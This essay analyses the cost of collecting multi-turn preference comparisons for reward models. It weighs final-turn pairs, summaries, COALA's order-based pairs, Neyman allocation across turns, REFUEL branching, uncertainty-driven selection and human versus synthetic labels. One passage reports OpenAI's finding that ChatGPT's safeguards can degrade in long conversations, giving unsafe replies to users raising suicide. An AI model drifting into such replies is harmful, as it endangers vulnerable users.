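Using several judges per pair and filtering strictly reduces the advantage of final-turn pairs. With three judges and 70% of pairs usable, the cost is (3 × 2.2) / 0.7 = 9.4 units for a logged history, 11.6 for a model-written one and 14.1 for one written for the purpose. All three are still below the 17.5 units for a single-path comparison, which is judged by only one person.

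However, the calculation for purpose-written histories assumes that their writers finish. If 30% of them quit after each exchange, as in single-path collection, a finished history costs 10.2 units instead of 3.3. With three judges and filtering, each usable comparison then costs 24 units, which makes single-path collection cheaper. Paying writers only for finished conversations would avoid this extra cost, but the people who quit would not be paid for the work they had done.

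### Reading a long history

The cost of the full set depends heavily on the time needed to read an earlier exchange. If reading one took less than about 0.2 units instead of 0.3, final-turn pairs with logged histories would cost less than a single path, even for a project that wanted every turn.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an average history of 2,638 characters. If earlier replies are as long as the final ones, this leaves about 230 characters for each user message. A judge at a given turn would then have to read roughly the following amounts.

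| Turn | History, in characters | Two replies | Total | History's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 3,390 | 3,600 | 6% |
| 3 | 4,100 | 3,390 | 7,500 | 55% |
| 6 | 9,900 | 3,390 | 13,300 | 74% |
| 7 | 11,800 | 3,390 | 15,200 | 78% |

A pair at turn 6 involves 3.7 times as much reading as one at turn 1. If judging time grew in proportion, the seven minutes that CH-Wang and colleagues measured for a pair of long answers would become about 26 minutes at turn 6. Three judges would then spend about 78 minutes in total on one comparison.

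Judges probably read the history faster than the replies. An earlier exchange has about half as much text as the latest message and its two replies. Reading it at the same speed would take up to 0.37 units, so the 0.3 in the example already implies some skimming. For 0.2, judges would have to read the history nearly twice as fast as the replies.

Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators check whether a reply contradicts or repeats anything earlier in the conversation, which requires knowing what came before. An annotator who skips to the last message may prefer a fluent reply that ignores an instruction from turn 1, and the label would then be wrong in a case where depth matters.

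The single-path contributor reads more in total but less per comparison. At these lengths, six turns with two replies each come to about 21,700 characters and yield six comparisons, while the outside judge reads 13,300 characters for one.

### Replacing the history with a summary

A judge might save time by reading a summary of the history instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*, but for a different task: recording a customer's preferences, such as a price under $50 or a particular colour, during a conversation with a service chatbot. Their format, IterChat, gives the annotator a list of the customer's known preferences and the most recent exchange. The annotator marks what has changed.

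One professional and three temporary annotators each labelled 288 full dialogues and the same amount of data in the IterChat format. The full dialogues took an average of 4.08 hours, or 51 seconds per item. The IterChat data took 2.92 hours, or about 37 seconds per item, which is 28% less time. The share of labels that exactly matched the correct answer was 73.42% for full dialogues and 84.37% for IterChat, a difference of 10.95 percentage points (the paper gives 11.95).

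The result suggests that leaving out the full history can save time without making annotators less accurate, but it probably overstates the saving for final-turn pairs. Wang and colleagues note that full dialogues usually require labels at several turns, while IterChat requires them only for the latest one. Some of the saving may therefore come from less labelling rather than less reading, and final-turn pairs wouldn't gain that part because they already need only one verdict. All four annotators also worked with both formats, so practice could have helped with whichever came second.

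The tasks also differ. A customer's preferences fit into a short list, and each label has a correct answer. A judge comparing two replies may need to know how the assistant phrased an explanation, what joke it has already made or where it made a mistake. A summary such as "the user asked for help with a budget" omits that the assistant added up the figures wrongly at turn 2, so the judge can't see the merit of a reply that corrects the sum.

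Somebody also has to produce the summary. IterChat generated the list of preferences first and had GPT-4 turn it into full dialogues, so those conversations never needed summarising. In the turn-6 example, a saving of 28% would reduce the cost with a logged history from 2.2 units to 1.6, but writing and checking a summary by hand could easily take more than the 0.6 units saved. That work is easier to justify when several judges share the summary. A model could write it cheaply, but an error would mislead all of them.

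A project could test this on its own data by showing one group of judges the full history and another a summary, then having both compare the same pairs of replies. If the groups agreed on the winner about as often as two groups with the full history would, the summary is probably good enough.

### Choosing the depth and keeping histories separate

Final-turn collection lets a project choose how many comparisons to collect at each turn. If it needs 2,000 at turn 6, it can look for 2,000 conversations of at least six turns. With a single path and a continuation rate of 70%, it would have to start nearly 12,000 conversations and collect 33,000 comparisons at earlier turns.

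People also drop out of logged conversations, which costs the project nothing but leaves the same bias towards certain people and subjects. Sampling can correct part of that bias. NVIDIA balanced its general and scientific prompts by topic and complexity, and a project could balance each turn in the same way. But sampling can't make up for conversations that hardly exist, such as long ones about simple facts.

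Separate histories also make each comparison more informative. In the example, the 2,941 single-path comparisons come from only 1,000 conversations, and a randomly chosen comparison shares its conversation with about three others. If results from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 1.92, so the set is equivalent to about 1,530 independent comparisons at 1.92 units each. The same number of final-turn pairs, each from a different logged conversation, costs 1.16 units per pair.

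This measure reverses the order again, making final-turn pairs with logged histories cheaper even when all turns are wanted. A correlation of just over 0.05 is enough for this. Pairs with model-written histories are also cheaper, at 1.62 units, but those with purpose-written histories are not, at 2.38. The measure assumes that the histories are independent, but if one model writes thousands of them from the same instructions, they may resemble each other almost as much as branches of one tree.

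### What an outside judge can't know

An outside judge has to guess what the user wanted. A user who asks for a shorter cover letter at turn 6 knows whether the letter was too long for the form or just boring, and can choose a reply accordingly, but an outside judge sees only the request. In Community Alignment and PRISM, the person who held the conversation also chose between the replies.

OpenAssistant doesn't have this advantage, because its rankers usually hadn't taken part in the conversations they ranked. The objection therefore supports single-path collection by one person more than it supports trees. Outsiders also have an advantage, because they haven't shaped the conversation to their own taste.

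The replies can also be out of date. Conversations in ShareGPT date from before April 2023, and a reward model trained only on histories from that period may not learn what people want after a much better fifth reply. Replacing the assistant's messages, as NVIDIA did, solves this only for a while, because the 17 models it used were current in August 2024 and are now more than two years old. The users' messages are older still, and people may have asked for simpler things when chatbots could do less. A project could regenerate the assistant's messages every year, but they would fit the users' follow-ups a little less naturally each time.

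Final-turn pairs also end before anyone can see the effects of the replies. A clarifying question may look unhelpful beside a complete answer but lead to a better result one turn later. NVIDIA's guidelines partly allow for this by telling annotators that they may assume the conversation continues and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply. But annotators still have to imagine what the user would say next.

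Single-path collection shows what followed the preferred reply, but the rejected one has no continuation, so nobody can check whether it would have turned out better. That comparison requires a tree that continues both replies, and even then the two follow-ups may come from different people. The need for both continuations is the best argument for paying for branches when a project wants to know which replies lead to good conversations.

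### Pairs made from earlier and later replies

Existing conversations can also supply pairs without new replies or judges. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) introduces a training method called COALA and a dataset of tutoring conversations to test it on. GPT-4o wrote both sides of all 26,621 conversations, each four to eight messages long.

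The usual approach, as Feng and Pilanci describe it, takes one pair from each conversation. One model generates several candidates for the last reply, and another scores them to pick a winner and a loser. Feng and Pilanci instead pair each tutor reply with the next one and label the earlier one as better. They reason that the earlier reply answers the student's message directly, while the later one is on the same subject but answers something else. A conversation with four tutor replies gives three pairs, because the last reply has nothing after it. The whole dataset gives 65,606 pairs, or about 2.5 per conversation.

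In one of the paper's examples, a student who describes themselves as a total beginner asks how to balance chemical equations, and the tutor lists the steps. The student says this seems complicated, so the tutor works through the reaction of hydrogen and oxygen to form water. The method records the list of steps as a better answer to the original question than the worked example, though a beginner might well have preferred the worked example from the start.

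These pairs seem to solve the shortage at late turns. If every conversation gives between one and three pairs, at least 12,364 of the pairs are at turn 3. In the cost formula, the history term is very small and the other terms in the numerator are close to zero, so the cost of a usable comparison depends mainly on u, the share of pairs that are usable.

None of these pairs are usable comparisons by the definition used here, because the two replies answer different messages. The later reply's history includes the earlier reply, which is labeled as the better one. Nobody judged the pairs, so the label reflects their order in the conversation, not a preference.

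COALA's pairs treat the later reply as though the tutor had given it in answer to the earlier message. In the notation of the Bradley–Terry model, both replies get the same context x, though they were written for different contexts. Replies with different histories could instead be compared by scoring each one in its own context, as in the theoretical argument for comparisons across prompts.

The pairs can still be useful for training. People would probably agree in most cases that the direct answer fits the question better, so a model could learn from the pairs to respond to the current message. That lesson is narrow, because two final-turn candidates usually both attempt the user's question. A model could also learn a shortcut from the wording. In the chemistry example and another about psychology, the rejected reply opens with "Absolutely", which makes sense after a follow-up but not at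 the start of a conversation. Still, the replies in a pair aren't trivially easy to tell apart. Classifiers that Feng and Pilanci trained on features from five language models identified the "chosen" reply only 61% to 72% of the time.

The paper's human study doesn't settle whether the labels are right, because participants never saw the pairs themselves. Instead, 107 people chose among answers from four models, three of which had been trained on the pairs by different methods. On tutoring questions, they chose the COALA model 39.1% of the time and the other two trained models 28.8% and 15.5% of the time. The lowest figure is about the same as the 16.6% for the model with no preference training. These results show that the pairs can help with some training methods. Feng and Pilanci describe the rule as a heuristic for short, factual dialogues, and they don't use it for their other three datasets.

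Checking the labels would be fairly cheap. If people judged 300 of the pairs as answers to the earlier message and agreed with the label 95% of the time, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. This would show how often the rule is right, at least for this kind of conversation. To get real comparisons at late turns, the project could keep the same histories, have a model write a second reply to one student message in each, and ask people to choose between the two replies.

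## Ways to divide an annotation budget across depth

If a project can choose how many comparisons to collect at each turn, the best split depends on its goal. To find out whether its reward model gets worse in long conversations, it needs about the same precision at every turn, so it should collect similar numbers of comparisons at turns 1, 3 and 6. To make the model right as often as possible for its users, it should collect comparisons in proportion to how often users reach each turn. If the main concern is rare but serious failures, it should collect more comparisons at the turns where those failures happen, even if few conversations get that far.

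### How long real conversations are

Most logged conversations with chatbots are short. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots and compared their length with that of conversations in older datasets. Two more medians come from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset about what users think during their conversations, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes tests of customer-service chatbots. In the table, one exchange is a user's message and the reply to it.

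| Collection | Origin | Mean exchanges | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free chatbot access in return for sharing the logs | 1.61 | 1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A website for trying out and comparing models | 2.02 | 1 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users shared | 3.51 | – |
| ShareChat | Public links from five chatbots | 4.62 | 2 |
| Customer service | A sample of 4,000 real chats | – | 3 |
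| *ThoughtTrace* | Conversations collected for research | – | 4 |

*ThoughtTrace* reports a median of 8 turns for its own data and 2 each for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The medians in *ShareChat* for those last two datasets are half as large, so *ThoughtTrace* evidently counts each message as a turn. The table halves the *ThoughtTrace* median to 4 for consistency.

The way researchers collect conversations has a large effect on their length. People probably share chats that were longer or more interesting than usual. Length also varies by product. Within ShareChat, conversations with ChatGPT average 5.28 exchanges, while those with the search tool Perplexity average 1.41. A company would therefore do better to take its weights from its own logs than from any public dataset.

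Filtering can also make conversations look longer than they are. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users react to answers, so they kept only the replies that a user had responded to. This removes every conversation with a single reply. Their English-language samples average 3.3 such replies per conversation for WildChat and 6.9 for ShareChat, well above the figures in the table. A project that based its weights on such a sample would collect more late comparisons than its users' actual behaviour warrants.

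Every conversation has exactly one first reply, so the share of all replies that are first replies is 1 divided by the mean. That share is 62% for WildChat, 50% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 22% for ShareChat.

*ThoughtTrace* reports that over 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations stop after one exchange, so fewer than 33% reach turn 2, and no more than that reach turn 3. Conversations average 2.02 replies, so turns 2 and 3 together have at most 33% of all replies, and turn 4 and beyond have at least 18%. A split of 50% for turn 1, 30% for turns 2 and 3, and 20% for later turns is a fair approximation.

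### Whether long conversations deserve more weight

A dataset with few deep comparisons is arguably fine as long as all replies matter equally. In that case, if half of the replies that users read are first replies, half of the comparisons should be at turn 1, and a reward model that is poor at turn 8 will rarely do any damage.

Dividing an annotation budget across depth requires counting replies rather than conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a third of conversations continue past the first exchange, and they contain about two thirds of the replies. A project that weighted each conversation equally would give these longer conversations about half the weight that matches their share of the replies.

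The stronger objection is that mistakes late in a conversation can do more harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that an update had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

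Those are OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which it describes as uncommon. The results support giving late turns more than proportional weight, at least on sensitive subjects, but don't show how much more. The tests also measured the finished chatbot, so more late comparisons would help only if the reward model was part of the problem.

Other evidence for giving deep comparisons extra weight is weaker than it looks. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) finds that LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with user feedback on a reply average 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole dataset, and that the feedback comes at turn 3.1 on average. This could mean that assistants make more mistakes in long conversations, but long conversations also have more opportunities for feedback, and users can't give any before turn 2.

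Biswas and Lin found that when users answered a reply containing a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. These challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. Users who challenged one reply also appeared more likely to challenge the next, but this pattern shrank considerably after accounting for differences between conversations. That seems a better reason to collect more comparisons from difficult conversations than to favour late turns in general.

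A project can multiply frequency by harm. Suppose the three groups of turns have 50%, 30% and 20% of the replies, and a mistake at turn 4 or later is twice as harmful as an earlier one. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum of 1.2 gives weights of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33.

### What survey statisticians would do

The number of comparisons to collect at each depth should depend on cost as well as weights, because a late comparison usually costs more than an early one. The standard solution in survey statistics is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

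Suppose a project wants to estimate a reward model's accuracy as a weighted average over groups of turns. For group d, let W be the weight, σ the standard deviation of a single result, c the cost of one comparison and n the number of comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the variance of the weighted average is

the sum over all groups of W²σ² / n.

One more comparison in a group reduces the variance by about W²σ² / n² and costs c, so an extra unit of budget buys a reduction of W²σ² / (cn²). If this were larger in one group than in another, the project could get a better estimate for the same cost by moving some budget between them. At the best division it is therefore equal in every group, which means that

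n is proportional to Wσ / √c.

Under this rule, the number of comparisons falls with the square root of their cost, so the project collects half as many, rather than a quarter as many, when each one costs four times as much.

The number to annotate in each group equals the total budget times that group's Wσ / √c, divided by the sum of Wσ√c over all groups. One example has three groups with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, equal variability, costs of 1, 1.5 and 4 units, and a total budget of 1,500 units.

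| | Weight | Unit cost | Comparisons | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 592 | 592 |
| Turns 2 to 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 290 | 435 |
| Turn 4 onward | 0.2 | 4 | 118 | 473 |

The last group gets 12% of the comparisons but nearly a third of the budget.

When measuring accuracy, it is reasonable to assume that early and late comparisons are equally variable, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong result, σ = √(p(1 − p)), is 0.46 if the reward model is right 70% of the time and 0.49 if it is right 60% of the time. Comparisons that share a tree are less informative, so σ should be higher for the late group where late comparisons are more clustered than early ones.

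The next table compares this division with three simpler ones that use the same 1,500-unit budget. The margins of error assume 70% accuracy at every turn.

| Division | Turn 1 | Turns 2–3 | Turn 4+ | Margin, weighted average | Margin, turn 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 592 | 290 | 118 | ±2.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| Equal spending | 500 | 333 | 125 | ±3.0 | ±8.0 |
| In proportion to weight | 429 | 257 | 171 | ±3.1 | ±6.9 |
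| Equal numbers | 231 | 231 | 231 | ±3.6 | ±5.9 |

The choice of allocation hardly affects the precision of the weighted average, and spending the same amount on each group is almost as good as the optimum. But Neyman allocation gives a much less precise estimate for late turns alone than equal numbers per group, so a project that wants to know whether its reward model fails on late turns should not use it.

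The result depends more on the inputs. With the harm-adjusted weights of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33, the late group gets 180 comparisons instead of 118. With the original weights, it gets 184 if late comparisons cost 2 units instead of 4. Halving the cost of late comparisons therefore increases their number about as much as treating late mistakes as twice as harmful.

The rule minimises the error of a weighted average, which suits a test set. It is less suited to training a reward model, where the goal is to minimise the model's mistakes, which depend on how quickly the model learns from each kind of comparison.

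Suppose the model's error rate in each group falls in proportion to n^(−0.3), and it learns nothing about one group from comparisons in another. The best n is then proportional to (W/c)^(1/1.3), which gives 619, 306 and 105 comparisons, close to the Neyman figures. However, a reward model surely learns something about third replies from first replies, and perhaps the reverse. Only an experiment can show how much carries over. Late comparisons are worth their price if little does, but if most does, the money is better spent on cheap comparisons at turn 1.

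### Minimum lengths and fewer replies at later turns

The most direct way to get a chosen number of comparisons at each turn is to set a quota for that turn and stop collecting there once it is full. However, a quota does not make more conversations reach the later turns. If 40% of conversations continued after each of the first three turns, a project would have to start about 1,850 of them to get 118 comparisons at turn 4, which would cost more than the entire budget of 1,500 units.

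A minimum conversation length addresses the shortage of deep comparisons by requiring people to continue. In PRISM, participants had to complete at least two turns, and the researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between 2 and 10 turns. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports a strong drop after the second turn, so the request for variety had a weaker effect than the requirement. A higher minimum would produce more late turns, but some participants would have nothing left to ask and would write follow-ups just to finish the task.

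PRISM also collected more responses at the first turn than at later ones. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then wrote two responses at every later turn. If all later turns had two responses, the published totals imply an average of about 3.75 responses per conversation at the first turn. The average is below four because the researchers dropped models that failed or took more than 30 seconds.

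This design reduced the amount of reading, since four responses at every turn would have required about 109,000 responses instead of 68,371. It also concentrated the comparisons at turn 1, which has at least 42,000 pairs, compared with about 19,000 at all later turns combined. A conservative count, in which no two pairs from one set share a reply, gives about 14,000 pairs at turn 1 and 19,000 later, so the comparisons are less concentrated at turn 1 than in the raw count.

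The two responses' scores differed less after turn 1, as one would expect when both come from the same model. Using different models for the two responses at later turns would probably give clearer preferences for the same amount of reading.

PRISM was fairly cheap for live conversations. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. If that average holds for all 1,500, the pay came to about £0.58 for each turn they judged, including time spent on a long survey. But the models had instructions to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so reading took much less time than it would with the long answers chatbots often give.

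### One path or an existing history

In single-path collection, which Anthropic and Meta used, the share of comparisons at each turn depends on how soon people stop. At a continuation rate of 70%, conversations of up to six turns yield 34% of their comparisons at turn 1, 40% at turns 2 and 3, and 26% from turn 4 onward. The share of late comparisons is larger than the Neyman example requires, and late comparisons cost no more than early ones if the project wants both. The project can't collect more comparisons from turn 4 onward without also paying for more from turns 1 to 3.

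Starting from existing histories gives it that control, and the supply looks ample. If at least 18% of the 2.02 million replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M are at turn 4 or later, the dataset has at least 360,000 points at which a project could ask for two new late replies. Many would be unsuitable because of their language, quality or content, but if even one in a hundred were suitable, there would be 3,600. The main weakness is that the conversations came from a site where people tried out models, and someone testing a chatbot may keep going for different reasons than someone who needs its help.

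### Branching at a random turn

REFUEL, a training method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced, branches at a turn chosen at random. In their main experiment, the procedure had five steps:

1. Pick a random length from one to five turns, and a random turn within that length.
2. Have the model talk with a simulated user, played by Llama-3.1-70B, for the full length.
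3. Go back to the chosen turn and have the model write a second reply.
4. Continue the conversation from that reply to the same length.
5. Score both conversations with a reward model, and train on the difference.

This method continues both replies at the chosen turn, unlike single-path collection, which continues only one. The two conversations share everything before that turn, so on average the difference in their scores reflects the two replies and what they led to.

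Choosing the length first makes early turns much more likely, because every length includes turn 1 but only a five-turn conversation includes turn 5. The first column of figures below is calculated from this rule. The other columns show how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's reply to the original Llama-3-8B's over 500 test conversations. Both comparison methods branch only at the last turn.

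| Turn | Chance of branching there | REFUEL | Last turn, new histories | Last turn, old histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 26% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 16% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| 4 | 9% | 57.2% | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| 5 | 4% | 58.6% | 57.8% | 48.4% |

REFUEL did well at turns 4 and 5 even though only about 13% of its branches were there, which suggests that a small share of late-turn data can be enough, at least when earlier branches also run to the end of the conversation. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the gap between REFUEL and last-turn branching with new histories is uncertain at any single turn. The gap between new and old histories is clearer at late turns. A model that learns only from another model's conversations gets little training in continuing its own.

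Random branching didn't help in every setting. In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and stayed the same whatever the model replied. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while branching old histories won 70.4% at the last turn and 34.4% at random turns. On Anthropic's data, the three methods were within about four points of one another. The benefit of random branching therefore seems to depend on using histories from the current model.

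All of this was simulated, including the user, the scores and the final judgements. With people in the user's role, early comparisons would take the most exchanges, which is unusual. Branching at turn h of a conversation with H turns takes 2H − h + 1 exchanges, because the project has to complete the rest of the conversation twice. In a five-turn conversation, a branch at turn 1 takes ten exchanges and one at turn 5 takes six.

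Simulated users avoid this expense but behave differently from people. In *Screen Before You Serve*, real customers wrote a median of 19 words per message and sent three messages, while simulated customers wrote 111 words and sent six. A quarter of the simulated conversations ran exactly to the limit of eight user messages. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also finds that simulated users write longer messages than people, but there they took fewer turns. The length of a simulated conversation seems to depend largely on the simulation's setup, so it is a poor guide to how many comparisons to collect at each turn.

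### Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty

A project can use the reward model's mistakes to choose what people or judge models label next, instead of fixing the number of labels for each turn in advance. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a detailed version of this method. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on pairs that people had checked, and then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong or scored with low confidence.

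Let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the reply people preferred. If p was 0.5 or lower, meaning a wrong or undecided prediction, the procedure retrieved the eight most similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. A correct prediction with p = 0.6 added four new pairs, and one with p = 0.9 added one. The project repeated the cycle eight times.

If a reward model makes more mistakes at late turns, this method will retrieve more late pairs without a quota. But the checked pairs must include enough late turns to reveal the mistakes, and the unlabelled pool must contain conversations that reach late turns. Ten late pairs in the checked set would reveal little about where the model fails at late turns.

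A new label helps when a reward model is unsure because it has seen too few similar comparisons, but not when it is unsure because the two replies are equally good. Suppose three people judge each pair and the project keeps a pair only if all three agree. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing the better reply, the pair survives 86% of the time. If the replies are so close that each choice is a coin toss, the pair still survives 25% of the time, with an arbitrary label.

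*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) finds benefits from selecting pairs with small predicted differences in score and from spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. However, its experiments used labels from a synthetic judge, and all pairs cost the same. Human annotators can take nearly four times as long to read a pair at turn 6 as at turn 1, so a project should choose pairs by their expected benefit divided by their cost.

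*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a useful way to test pair-selection methods at an equal labelling budget. It trains reward models on selected and on random pairs, has each model pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and measures how good the chosen responses are. Running the same test separately for each turn would show whether selection helps where data are sparse. The paper uses two other reward models to judge the responses, so people would still have to confirm any gain.

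### Dividing the work between people and model judges

Another way to pay for late comparisons is to use human annotators only where models are unreliable. In the simplest version, a model judges every pair, and people also judge the pairs where its confidence is low.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Several language models then labelled the larger set, including difficult pairs added in response to the reward model's mistakes. The researchers guided these models by showing them similar pairs with human labels. In a second stage, the researchers used no further human labels and kept pairs without relabelling if the reward model was already confident about them.

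A model can label a pair wrongly with high confidence. This is most likely where its training data contains few human judgements, which in most datasets means late turns. It may also rate the more fluent reply higher even when that reply contradicts something from five messages earlier. If the project sends only low-confidence pairs to people, it will never find these mistakes.

To find the model's errors, people could check a random sample of its judgments from each group of turns. If they judged 100 pairs per group and agreed with the model 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop to 60% agreement at late turns, in which case people should judge more of the late pairs themselves.

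Cheap labels from a model, or pseudo-labels, can also improve an estimate without replacing human labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) develops a theory for combining pseudo-labels, which may be biased, with people's judgements about which of two pseudo-labels is closer to the truth. It derives an optimal way to choose what people should judge under a fixed budget. Like Neyman allocation, the method aims to estimate a quantity efficiently.

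### Experiments at equal cost

A fair comparison of collection methods should hold cost constant, since a method with twice the budget ought to do better. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They priced human comparisons at $1.30 each, based on what another project had paid crowdworkers, and calculated that a synthetic comparison of helpfulness cost about 1 cent. They trained three open models on each kind of data with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data.

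Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. For helpfulness, human data from *HelpSteer3-Preference* matched synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summaries, human data didn't match synthetic data at any budget tested.

For these results, the researchers took human labels from existing datasets and estimated their price. The estimate is probably too low for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, because several annotators labeled each pair and wrote explanations. A language model judged the outcomes. On 50 comparisons of helpfulness, it agreed with two of the paper's authors 72% and 76% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The synthetic conversations had only one to three turns, so the experiment can't show whether cheap labels work as well at turn 6.

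Averaged over repeated runs, mixtures of human and synthetic data rarely beat the better single source. The researchers had a budget of $13,000 and spent 95% to 99% of it on human data and the rest on synthetic data. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, every mixture won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

However, the labels in this mixture were assigned by budget share, without regard to which examples were difficult, so it doesn't test the idea of sending hard pairs to people. It does show that budget shares can be a misleading guide to the mix of examples. At these prices, a project that spends 90% of its budget on people still gets about 14 synthetic examples for every human one.

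*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tests whether it is better to collect more replies per prompt or more prompts. It simulates the annotation by taking scores from a reward model, adding errors and sorting the replies through pairwise comparisons. It measures annotation cost by the number of comparisons, which leaves out the time people need to read each new reply.

For the same number of comparisons, test sets with more replies per prompt better predicted how useful a reward model would be for picking the best of several replies. With a small budget, this benefit shrank quickly as the number of replies grew. Extra replies made no significant difference when predicting how useful the reward model would be for guiding further training of a language model. These results apply to test sets, and a project that collects training data might need a different balance.

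The *InterMT* experiment is closer to a test of how to divide comparisons across turns, and it used human labels. The judge trained on three turns did better than the judge trained on one, but the experiment matched the amount of data, not the cost. At the unit costs in the Neyman example, a comparison costs 1 unit at turn 1 and an average of 1.33 units when comparisons are spread evenly over the first three turns. With equal budgets, the three-turn judge would get 25% fewer comparisons, though it might still do better.
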